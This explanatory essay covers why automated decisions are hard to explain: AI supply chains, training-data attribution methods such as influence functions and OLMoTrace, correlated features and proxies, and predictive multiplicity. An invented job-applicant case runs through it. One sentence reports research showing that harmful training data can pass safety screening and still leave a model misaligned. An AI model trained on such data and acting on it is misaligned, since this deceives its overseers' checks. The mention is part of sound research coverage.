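# How complex AI models and supply chains hide the reasons for decisions and the harms they amplify

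## What it means to explain an automated decision, and who builds the system

AI systems now make or prepare many decisions about people, such as whom an employer interviews, who receives a welfare payment and which patients get extra care. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out, from the system itself, why it gave an output. Many of these systems are hard to interpret, partly because their calculations are too large for anyone to follow and partly because of how companies build them. Most organisations that use AI now buy a system or assemble one from parts that other companies made. A product's AI supply chain is the network of organisations, datasets, models and services behind it. When a decision goes wrong, the person affected may find nobody who knows why, and a mistake that nobody can trace may recur in thousands of other cases.

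### A rejected job application

An applicant sends an employer a scanned CV, receives a rejection the same afternoon, and asks why. The recruiter's hiring product shows a score of 0.35 for her, below the employer's cut-off of 0.60. The company that makes the product can add little, because it sent her application to a second company's model to be scored. That model's only input was a short table of facts (years of employment, qualifications, job titles) that a third company's text-extraction tool had pulled from the scan, using a fourth company's optical character recognition (OCR) program, which turns a picture of a page into letters.

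The applicant is invented, but the chain of OCR, text extraction, candidate scoring and hiring tool is an example from *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025).

The scoring model illustrates most of the field's basic vocabulary. Its maker began with a dataset, the records of several thousand people whom earlier clients had hired. Each record contains features, the measured inputs that the model uses, such as length of employment, and a label, the answer that the model should learn to predict. The company used the rating a manager gave the person after a year in the job as the label. A learning algorithm works through the records and adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions come close to the labels. After training, the weights determine the output for every later applicant.

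In a very simple scoring model there might be three of them:

score = 0.20 + 0.05 × years of employment + 0.10 × relevant qualifications

The applicant has worked for seven years and has one relevant qualification, so she should have scored 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.65 and passed. The formula gives a score of 0.35 to somebody with one year of employment. Her CV has two columns, and the extraction tool matched her jobs with the wrong dates.

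That tool has a more complicated origin than the scoring model. The extraction company started with a base model, a general model that others adapt for their own products. This one was a large language model that a fifth company had trained on text from the web. The extraction company then fine-tuned it, meaning it trained the model further on a smaller collection of CVs. Both rounds of training shaped the weights now in use.

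### What the applicant is asking for

Her "why" combines three questions. She may want to know how the scoring model computes a score for anyone, which the formula shows. She may want to know why she in particular got 0.35, which requires both the formula and the inputs it received. Or she may be asking who made the choices behind the result, which the model's weights don't record. This includes who decided to define "a good employee" by a manager's rating after twelve months, who set the cut-off at 0.60, and who bought an extraction tool without trying it on two-column pages.

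Mittelstadt's survey of the field, *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, makes much the same distinction. Interpretability covers how a model works and how it arrived at a particular output, while transparency covers who designed the system, how they tested it and who governs it. An explanation is a statement, by a person or a tool, of why the system gave a particular output. If the model is a formula with three weights, anyone can read the explanation from the formula itself. If it has many millions of weights, a separate tool usually has to produce the explanation afterwards, and this post hoc explanation may not match what the model computed.

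Mittelstadt notes that naming one critically influential feature value can be enough to explain a single output. Telling the applicant "Your recorded employment was one year" would let her see that the record is false and dispute it. The explanation is also faithful, meaning that it matches what the scoring model computed. But it leaves out the cause of the mistake, which happened in another company's software before the scoring model received any data.

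The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people profiled by automated systems a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two years before it took effect, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) proposed that an adequate explanation must at least describe how input features relate to predictions, so that a person could learn, for instance, which features count most. That is a sensible minimum for one model in one company, but the same difficulty arises in a supply chain, where it is less clear what the input features are. The scoring company's input is the number 1 in a column headed "years", while the applicant's is a scanned page listing seven years.

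Terms in this area have no settled meaning, as Mittelstadt concedes, and official documents do not always use them as he does. The US standards agency NIST (2023), in its AI Risk Management Framework, ties transparency to "what happened" in a system, explainability to "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability to "why", including what the output means to the user. The applicant's formula would count as explainability under NIST's definitions but as interpretability under Mittelstadt's. A vendor's promise of a "transparent" product therefore means little unless the vendor specifies which of the applicant's questions it will answer.

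### The supply chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues describe AI supply chains as directed graphs: points (nodes) that arrows (edges) connect. Each node is a component, either a dataset or a model, and an arrow runs from one component to another that depends on it. A component's parents are the nodes with an arrow leading directly to it. Its ancestors are all the nodes from which one can reach it by following arrows. The hiring example looks like this:

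| Component | Who supplies it | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Base-model company | None |
| Base model | Base-model company | Web text |
| Collection of CVs | Extraction company | None |
| OCR program | OCR company | Its own training data |
| Text-extraction tool | Extraction company | Base model, collection of CVs, OCR program |
| Records of past hires | Scoring company | None |
| Scoring model | Scoring company | Text-extraction tool, records of past hires |
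| Hiring product | Hiring-product company | Scoring model |

The scoring model is built directly from two components, but at least six contribute to it once the sources of those two are counted. Most of the six or more belong to companies that may have no contract with the model's maker.

The arrows represent two different relations. The arrow from the records of past hires to the scoring model represents training, which happened once, so a flaw in those records can affect every applicant. The arrow from the extraction tool represents new data sent with each application, and a flaw there may affect only people whose CVs have an unusual layout. Anyone investigating a rejection has to check for both kinds of flaw.

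The graph also allows a compact statement of what each company can test. Let x be the material that the applicant submitted. Hopkins and colleagues write h for what a component does with the inputs it receives, and f for the whole route from x to that component's output:

f(x) = h(x, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x))

The functions f₁ to fₙ are the corresponding routes to the component's parents. The scoring model's h is the three-weight formula, while f is what happened to the applicant, including the misread dates. The scoring company can run h as often as it likes, but it cannot freely run the software upstream. An explanation that companies piece together from their separate parts loses accuracy as the chain gets longer.

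Any such graph leaves things out, and the eight-node one for a hiring product leaves out a great deal. Hopkins and colleagues include only datasets and models in theirs, setting computing power aside. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, include all the actors linked by data flows, among them those who run servers, networks and cloud services. All of this also depends on ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, examined 48 open-source projects of the kind that production AI systems use and counted 4,664 direct dependencies on other software packages. With indirect dependencies included, the total came to 11,508 packages, and the stack to some 392 million lines of code.

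### Why companies buy the parts

According to Hopkins and colleagues, a single organisation, often a single researcher, used to collect the data, choose the model, train it and test it. Outside groups took over the data work first. Open collections such as ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, spared researchers from gathering their own, and services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk later sold labelling by the task. Training followed, as researchers found that adapting an existing model to a new task took far less computing power than training a new one. After 2022, general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini made it normal for one company to train a base model on a very large dataset and another to fine-tune it into a specialised product.

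Organisations rent AI systems instead of building them mainly because of cost and expertise. Cobbe and colleagues note that building an advanced system takes large quantities of relevant data, scarce specialists, and a lot of storage and computing power. A handful of firms have these and rent out their systems over the internet, and their customers often resell them under another name. The paper gives the example of university exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. Hopkins and colleagues regard the trend as good on the whole because it lowers costs and lets firms specialise. That seems fair, since a scoring model built by a small employer would not obviously treat job applicants better.

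The best recent figures on how commonly businesses buy AI systems rather than build them come from the UK. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. Among those using AI for language and text, 71% had bought a ready-made system and 14% had developed one in-house. For machine learning, the figures were 55% and 24%. The in-house figures overstate how many businesses built their own systems, because they include those that adapted existing software. In follow-up interviews, many businesses said they bought systems because they lacked the expertise to build them. One small retailer said, "We're just not technically smart enough to try and create our own." Some businesses cited cost.

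Hiring is a fairly common use of AI. Of the businesses that had AI or planned to adopt it, 26% named human resources as an area for it, as did 53% of the large ones. The survey left out public administration, education and health care, so it doesn't show how welfare offices or hospitals get their systems. Earlier EU data show a similar pattern. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that 53% of EU enterprises using AI in 2021 had purchased ready-to-use commercial products. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so comparing them can't establish a trend.

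### Three kinds of opacity, and what a supply chain adds

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three barriers that people often lump together when they call an algorithm a black box. As Goodman and Flaxman summarise them, the first is that companies and other institutions may deliberately keep their procedures secret. The second is that most people lack the technical skill to understand the code even if they get it. The third is a mismatch between machine learning, which optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once, and human reasoning, which handles a few factors at a time. Goodman and Flaxman thought that the GDPR's duties to inform people went some way towards dealing with secrecy, and that its requirement for plain language was an attempt to deal with the skills gap. They saw the mismatch as a further problem for the people who choose and design the algorithms.

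A supply chain adds most to secrecy. A company that builds the whole system may hide its workings from the applicant, but its own engineers can inspect them. In a chain, the suppliers also keep things from one another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that knowledge of risks stays with individual suppliers, "most likely" for reasons of commercial confidentiality, though this is only a plausible guess at the motive. It also describes cases that fit Burrell's category of deliberate secrecy badly, because a supplier may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when two companies' technologies are combined. The extraction company, for example, never hid its trouble with two-column pages and may not have known about it. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a participant cannot see who else is involved or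 what they do. This horizon can exist even when nobody means to conceal anything.

The effect on technical skill is more mixed. A specialist supplier probably knows more about extracting text than any employer would, so the chain as a whole may gain expertise. But the applicant talks only to a recruiter, and DSIT's interviewers found that businesses already using AI were often unclear about which technologies their tools were built on. Burrell's skills gap therefore exists between the company and its suppliers as well as between the public and the company.

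The mismatch with human reasoning exists even in a single large model with no supply chain. Supply chains make it worse where they blend components. Hopkins and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a soup, because once the base model and the new data are combined, nobody can easily separate what each contributed. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes the same observation about AI supply chains more generally. The length of the chain does not create this barrier, since a chain of short formulas would stay readable to anyone who had all of them.

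If all five companies opened their files to the applicant, a patient adviser could probably find the wrong dates within an hour by comparing the extracted table with her CV. It would be much harder to explain why the extraction tool reads a two-column page that way, because the answer lies in weights produced by training on a vast body of text, and no file lists the reasons.

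## How training data shape a model without leaving a traceable reason

The extraction tool in the hiring example mixes up the dates on two-column CVs, and its training data may well be the cause. Suppose an engineer preparing CVs for fine-tuning deleted every file that the company's software could not convert cleanly into text. That would have removed most two-column CVs, leaving the model little chance to learn the layout, and nothing in the remaining files would show that it was missing. Building a dataset involves many such decisions, and if nobody writes them down, people can rarely identify them from the finished dataset.

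### Decisions that disappear before training

The scoring company chose to collect records of people its clients had hired. Rejected applicants never received a manager's rating, so the model cannot learn whether any of them would have done well. An auditor who sees only the records of several thousand hires cannot tell how many people applied or which groups the clients never considered.

Researchers can measure how the choice of training text affects a language model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models of the same design as GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, and tested them on 7,731 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one model on 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public-domain and openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The two names in a fact appeared together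 at least ten times for 601 of the facts in the first text and for 3,221 in Wikipedia. The Wikipedia model answered 13.4% of the facts correctly, and the other model 3.6%. Someone who had only the two models' weights would see the difference in scores but not the reason for it.

The label comes next, and it is often a proxy, meaning a measurement used in place of another. The scoring company used a manager's rating as a proxy for being a good employee, and one health-care algorithm used the cost of treatment as a proxy for medical need. A "2" in the ratings column does not record which manager gave it, what instructions the manager had, or whether a colleague would have disagreed. For language models, the labels are often people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20–40% of this preference data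 is noisy. If the developer keeps only the winning answer and not the individual votes, nobody can later tell the clear preferences from the near ties.

Developers then filter the data to remove duplicates, junk and text they consider harmful. Unless they keep the filtering rule and a sample of what it deleted, nobody can check either. Filtering can also have unexpected effects. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that supported particular facts and retrained, some answers to other questions improved. For instance, once "Warsaw" was no longer a competing answer, a model could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital, which the original had failed to do. An engineer without the filter's log would have no reason to connect that improvement with sentences about Poland. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, also showed that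 harmful training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Developers usually train a large model on several sources and choose their proportions and order. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists the full training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The first stage of training used 4,575 billion tokens, the second 34 billion and the last, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant, 1.6 billion. The last stage supplied only about 0.03% of the tokens, so a list of sources without their amounts and order would give a poor idea of what shaped the assistant's answers. Many developers publish less. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier open collection of text, compares a model trained on that collection with a similar model, StableLM 2, but can describe StableLM 2's data composition only as "not shared".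 Without the composition, a reader cannot tell whether better data or better design explains a higher score.

Some of the text may also be synthetic, written by another model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write training documents about invented facts, and they published the prompts, the sampling ranges and the rules for rejecting bad documents. A developer who keeps only the finished text loses these details. The reason for an odd phrase may then lie in a discarded prompt or in the other model's training data. Traits of the model that wrote the text can also pass to the model trained on it.

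### One example's influence

Even a perfect record of these choices would not show which examples caused a particular output. During training, the learning algorithm takes a small batch of examples, calculates how to change the weights to reduce the error on that batch, and adjusts them slightly. It then repeats the process with the next batch, starting from the adjusted weights. The final weights are the combined result of all these adjustments and don't record what each example contributed.

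A model with one weight is enough to show the problem. Suppose that the scoring company predicts a manager's rating, out of ten, by multiplying an applicant's years of employment by a weight w. It trains the model on five past hires. The value of w with the smallest total squared error is

w = (sum of years × rating) ÷ (sum of years²)

For the five people in the table below, both sums come to 50, so w is 1, and an applicant with three years of employment gets a score of 3. These five people can't be identified from the weight, because a single past employee with one year of employment and a rating of 1 would have produced the same weight.

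The standard way to link an output to a training example is to ask how the output would change if the developer retrained the model without that example. This change is the example's influence on the output.

| Person | Years | Rating | w without this person | Applicant's score without this person | Influence | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.98 | 2.94 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
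| B | 2 | 3 | 0.96 | 2.87 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0.91 | 2.74 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 0.76 | 2.29 | −0.71 | −0.48 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 1.60 | 4.80 | +1.80 | +0.90 |

E's record alone lowers the applicant's score by 1.8 points, but that doesn't explain why E got a 2. E may have been a poor employee, the manager may have marked everybody harshly, or somebody may have typed the wrong digit. Only a record of how the company collected its labels could show which.

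When examples repeat each other, judging them one at a time can also understate their combined influence. If E's record is in the file twice, w falls to 0.8 and the applicant's score to 2.4. Deleting one copy raises the applicant's score by 0.6, while deleting both raises it by 2.4. Such repetition is normal in text from the web, where dozens of articles may state the same fact in different words.

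### The influence-function approximation

Retraining a one-weight model five times takes no effort. Measuring the influence of every document on OLMo-2-32B-Instruct in the same way would take about 3.2 billion training runs. Statisticians already had a shortcut, the influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. For a model trained on n examples, the effect of removing example z on the output f for an input x is roughly

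change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the effect of nudging that weight.

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss, where loss is the measure of error that training reduces. If the model already fits the example perfectly, this term is zero and so is the estimated influence.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average training loss curves as the weights move away from their trained values. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the loss of one example's pull into a movement of the weights. Where the curve is shallow, a slight pull moves them a long way.
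- ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output. It converts the movement of the weights into a change in the applicant's score.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from the fact that, in a fully trained model, the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out, so the gradient of the total loss is zero. If one example counts for slightly more or less, the weights settle at a nearby point where the pulls cancel again. Calculus gives the direction and rate of that shift, and the formula extends it in a straight line to the point where the example counts for nothing.

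In the five-person case, every term is a single number. The model predicts 5 for E, who got 2, so the error is 3. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient for E is the error times E's years, or 3 × 5 = 15. The Hessian is the average of the squared years, 10. The output gradient is the applicant's years, 3. The estimate is therefore 1/5 × 3 × 1/10 × 15 = 0.9, half of the true effect. The formula ranks all five people correctly and is nearly exact for A, but it is least accurate for E, who has the largest effect, because it assumes a tiny change and E accounts for 25 of the 50 in the sum of squared years.

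### Why large networks strain the formula

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a version of GPT-2 with 125 million weights, that makes more than 15 quadrillion entries, which nobody can store, let alone invert, so researchers use approximations. K-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with two smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these hold two million numbers instead of a trillion. EK-FAC refines this method. TRAK uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, then averages the results over several trained models. TracIn does not use the Hessian. It checks, at several saved points during training, whether the example and the output would change the weights in the same direction.

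Even an exact calculation would rest on assumptions that don't hold for neural networks. The formula requires training to have reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training before that, and the loss is flat or curves downwards in many directions, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Adding a penalty for moving away from the current weights is the usual fix, and it makes the calculation possible. But Sindlinger and colleagues point out that such fixes shift the result away from the effect of removing an example and retraining.

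Chance also makes a model's behavior harder to trace to its training data. Two training runs on identical data can produce different models because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) divides the error in any estimate of the data's influence into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from this randomness, which no method can attribute to the data. An applicant may therefore ask which records caused her score when the data only partly determined it.

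### Retraining, replaying and searching the text

Retraining a model without a given example provides the ground truth about that example's influence, but it requires many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of only 1,024 text sequences. It repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds to average out the randomness, for a total of 2,550 training runs. A technique called datamodels reduces the number of runs by training models on random subsets of the data, then fitting a regression that predicts the output from which examples were present. Each coefficient estimates one example's influence, though the technique still requires training a great many models.

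MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, works backwards through one recorded training run to calculate how each example affected the final output through every update. They tested it by deleting random 1% portions of the data, retraining, and comparing the actual change in the model's error with the predicted change. For a small image classifier, the correlation between the two was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion weights that they fine-tuned, it was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as the deleted share rose towards 20%, because it also assumes that the effect of a large change is proportional to that of a tiny one.

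For each output it explains, MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as training the model. It also needs the complete data, the starting weights and the exact order of the examples. The company that makes the scoring model could perhaps afford this for one disputed rejection, if it had kept all of that information. The base-model company would have to repeat its largest expense several times. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed to explain many outputs by combining them in each backward pass, and its experiments went up to a language model with 92 million weights.

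Searching the training text takes far less computation. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built, looks for passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. The developers sort every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the program can find the longest match for any phrase without reading the whole collection. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the conversation. Searching all 3.2 billion documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens, takes about four and a half seconds.

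Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output. A model might have produced the same sentence without being trained on that page, or have learned it from a paraphrase that the search cannot find. The search also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables, and the true source no longer ranked first for passages longer than 15 tokens. The tool also needs the full training data, which most commercial developers do not release.

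### What happens when researchers remove the data

The fairest way to compare these methods is to delete the training examples each one chooses, retrain the model without them, and measure how much the output changes. Researchers often avoid this because retraining takes a lot of computation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), for instance, mainly measures how much the chosen examples add to the probability of a given output, which takes less computation, and uses full retraining to validate that measure.

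Yu and colleagues retrained a language model with 300 million weights. They took 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning and the 11,522 training examples that state those facts. They used each method to pick the same number of examples to delete. When retrained on the full data, the model got 86% of the 50 facts right on average.

| Examples removed | Share of the fact-stating examples among them | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
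|---|---|---|
| Every example that states the facts | 100% | 9 |
| Chosen by text matching (BM25) | 76% | 15 |
| Chosen by TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 |
| Chosen by TRAK, corrected | 24% | 40 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 30 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, corrected | 27% | 44 |

Surprisingly, the first row shows that the model could still answer roughly three-quarters of the questions after every sentence stating the facts was removed. Removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC did over three times as much damage, although it left most of those sentences in place. This is partly because EK-FAC's choices included examples that teach a general pattern, such as how to answer questions about birthplaces, and removing them also harmed the model's answers about other facts of the same type. An investigator who searched for the sentence behind an answer would find many plausible sources, most of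 which made little difference.

The corrected versions differ from the published ones in a single factor. The standard gradient for a word shrinks as the model becomes more confident in it, and at 99% confidence only a hundredth of it remains. The published methods therefore gave the least weight to the words the model had learned best. This simple change raised TRAK's effect from 8 points to 40, which is a little alarming because people had been using the uncorrected scores for years.

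Repetition also hides sources from these methods, as it did with the two copies of E's record. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%, and EK-FAC's rate dropped from 70% to 45%. Plain text matching found nearly all the right documents, partly because the invented facts contained unusual names. Using the corrected gradients and scoring each document by its ten most relevant words brought several methods close to 100% on this task, but they did much worse on rules that combine several conditions.

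Sindlinger and colleagues tested K-FAC and two other approximations on facts and points of grammar that a model no longer learned when they retrained it without the relevant sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked examples contained it. For facts, the figure never passed 35%. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top examples mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, such as Paris without France. Some of these may be genuine influences, since a model can learn to favour "Paris" as an answer just from seeing it often. They would still be poor evidence in a dispute, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that attribution errors could lead to unwarranted blame. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also cautions against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples, particularly where the consequences are serious.

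Attribution methods seem to work better when a behaviour has a narrow source. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada, then removed the ten top-ranked examples for each name and retrained. Removing the examples that attribution methods ranked highest reduced the false answers more than removing those picked by simpler baselines. Toxic language was harder to remove. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) deleted the examples that standard influence functions ranked as most responsible for it and retrained a small model. Deleting up to a tenth of the data cut toxicity by at most 10%, and deleting half cut it by 33%. If the scoring model gives lower marks to people with career breaks, the cause, like that of the toxic language, is more likely to be a slight tendency across thousands of ratings than any single record.

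## How features and learning algorithms tangle the reasons for a score

To find out whether its model marks people down for career breaks, the scoring company might start by reading the weights. Suppose its data include a, the years an applicant has spent in work, and b, the years since the applicant left education. None of the past hires in the training data ever took a break, so the two columns are identical. If the best score is twice the number of years, the learning algorithm can write it in any number of ways, including these four:

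| Score | Past hire with no break (a = 5, b = 5) | Applicant with a three-year break (a = 4, b = 7) | Effect of each year of break, for the same time in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 10 | 8 | None |
| 2b | 10 | 14 | Adds 2 points |
| a + b | 10 | 11 | Adds 1 point |
| 3a − b | 10 | 5 | Deducts 1 point |

The four scores match for every past hire, so testing on those records cannot tell them apart. But someone reading the weights would draw a different conclusion from each score about what the company rewards. With a cut-off of 10, the applicant passes under 2b and a + b and fails under the other two.

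The learning algorithm determines which version the company gets. Many algorithms add a penalty for large weights to the error they minimise. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, the algorithm produces a + b, which has a penalty of 2, compared with 4, 4 and 10 for the others. If the penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, the first three versions tie at 2, and the result may depend on the order of the columns. An algorithm that builds decision trees has to split on one column at a time, and if columns tie, it may use the one it tried first. Engineers usually choose these settings to reduce errors, without considering career breaks, but here the choice determines what happens to the first applicant who has had one.

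Two features in real data are rarely identical. If they are strongly correlated, the few records in which they differ determine how the algorithm divides the weight between them, so a handful of unusual people can change that division a lot.

### Proxies and unrecognisable features

Correlation also makes proxies work. If a company deletes ethnicity from its data, a model may still recover much of the same information from postcodes or languages. People can also wrongly conclude that a model uses race when it doesn't. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that most models for predicting rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with. Someone could therefore build a second model that reproduces most of the predictions from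 race, and say that a person "is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That explanation would fit the predictions but misdescribe how the original model calculated them.

Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in its 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. She may be right about the formula. But ProPublica also found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk, and that finding doesn't depend on which features the formula contains.

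Even a feature that isn't a proxy for something else can be hard to recognise by the time it reaches the model. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, worked with social workers who screen reports of possible child abuse with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. The model is linear, one of the easiest kinds to interpret, but it has more than 400 features. Most of the social workers' confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the style of explanation. Some features were confusingly worded. Linear models can't take categories, so developers turn each category into yes-or-no columns, and the screen displays phrases such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Other features were clear but still made no sense to the social workers. The risk score fell significantly when both parents' dates of birth were missing, which one expert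 said they couldn't "imagine is protective". A missing date may stand in for something about how the record was created, but the feature's weight can't show whether it does.

Developers also rescale columns, so that seven years of employment becomes "0.8 above average", and fill gaps with estimates that a reader may take for facts. Combining measurements into an abstract feature can help. Teachers of online courses understand "participation" more readily than separate counts of video hours and homework attempts, but the term doesn't show how it was calculated. Zytek and colleagues give the example of "test grade over time", which might be the slope of a student's grades or the gap between the latest grade and the average. They recommend converting features back into ordinary terms before showing them to anyone, and note that common machine-learning software has tools for encoding categories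 but none for reversing the encoding.

### What a person can read from each kind of model

Even when the features are clear, the form of the model affects how easily people can see the reasons for a score. Rudin lists three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. A man of 22 with two prior offences can see which rule applied to him, and that it would not have applied at 24.

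Another of Rudin's examples is a linear score, which adds up points, and each fact counts the same for everyone. It gives one point for each of four facts, including two or more prior arrests and release from prison between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts a point for release at 40 or over. If the arrests and the age at release are the only facts that apply to the 22-year-old man, he has two points, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years. If he were released at 30 instead, he would have one point and a risk of 50%.

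A single decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. One person's path through the tree is easy to follow. Describing the whole tree is harder, because the same feature can appear on several branches with different cut-offs.

Boosted trees are too complex to understand by reading them. The algorithm builds a small tree, measures its errors, builds a second tree to correct them, and repeats the process, often for hundreds of trees. It then adds up their outputs to get the final score. Each question in a tree is easy to understand, but the reason for a person's score is spread across hundreds of paths, and a later tree may partly cancel what an earlier one did with the same feature. A neural network doesn't even have individual questions to read, since each layer mixes the features together. Tools such as LIME and SHAP produce a short list of influential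 features for both kinds of model, but these post hoc explanations have to be checked against the model.

### Counting interactions

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the CORELS list, two prior offences lead to a prediction of arrest at age 22 but make no difference at 30. A model with n features has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a model with 315 features, like the one Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud, has 49,455. Checking each pair for one minute would take 103 eight-hour days, and there are also 5,159,805 possible groups of three. A trained model uses only a fraction of these combinations, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

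Some models allow few or no interactions between features. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, which makes each contribution very easy to isolate, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) observes. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that usually also allows a limited number of pairs of features to interact.

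Some patterns consist only of interactions. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever an odd number of three conditions hold. Knowing whether one or even two of them hold gives no hint of the answer. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) included a test based on this kind of parity rule, and every model it compared performed close to chance.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

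With two conditions instead of three, the same puzzle produces a different problem. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, imagine 100 people in four groups of 25. The right answer is "yes" for people who meet exactly one condition. No linear score can get all four groups right. The best it can do is 75 people out of 100, and there are four ways to do it, each of which gives up on a different group:

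| Conditions met | Right answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Second only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| First only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Any two of these models disagree about 50 people. The answer for each of the 100 people depends on which model someone picks, and accuracy is no reason to pick one over another.

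The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a small margin of the best:

R(ε) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε }

H is the class of candidate models, such as all linear scores, L is the loss, h* is the model with the lowest loss, and ε is the margin. Predictive multiplicity means that models in the set reach different decisions about the same person. Marx and colleagues measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set disagrees with the chosen one. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the developer replaced the chosen model with one other model in the set. In the table, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

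Rates of conflicting predictions are lower in real data but still high. Using ProPublica's COMPAS data and linear models, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one changed the prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was used. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) used small decision trees on a version of the same data. They searched exhaustively and found more than two million good trees, which gave conflicting predictions for about 52% of people. Just 500 trees, trained with varied samples and settings, gave conflicting predictions for 48%. A company could therefore get a fair idea of how many people are affected by retraining its model a few hundred times.

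Such figures depend on the margin, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right margin varies with the application. They also depend on the kind of model. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), researchers can list the whole Rashomon set for sparse decision trees, additive models and scoring systems, but for complex models such as neural networks they have to search for members or sample them, for instance by changing the random seed.

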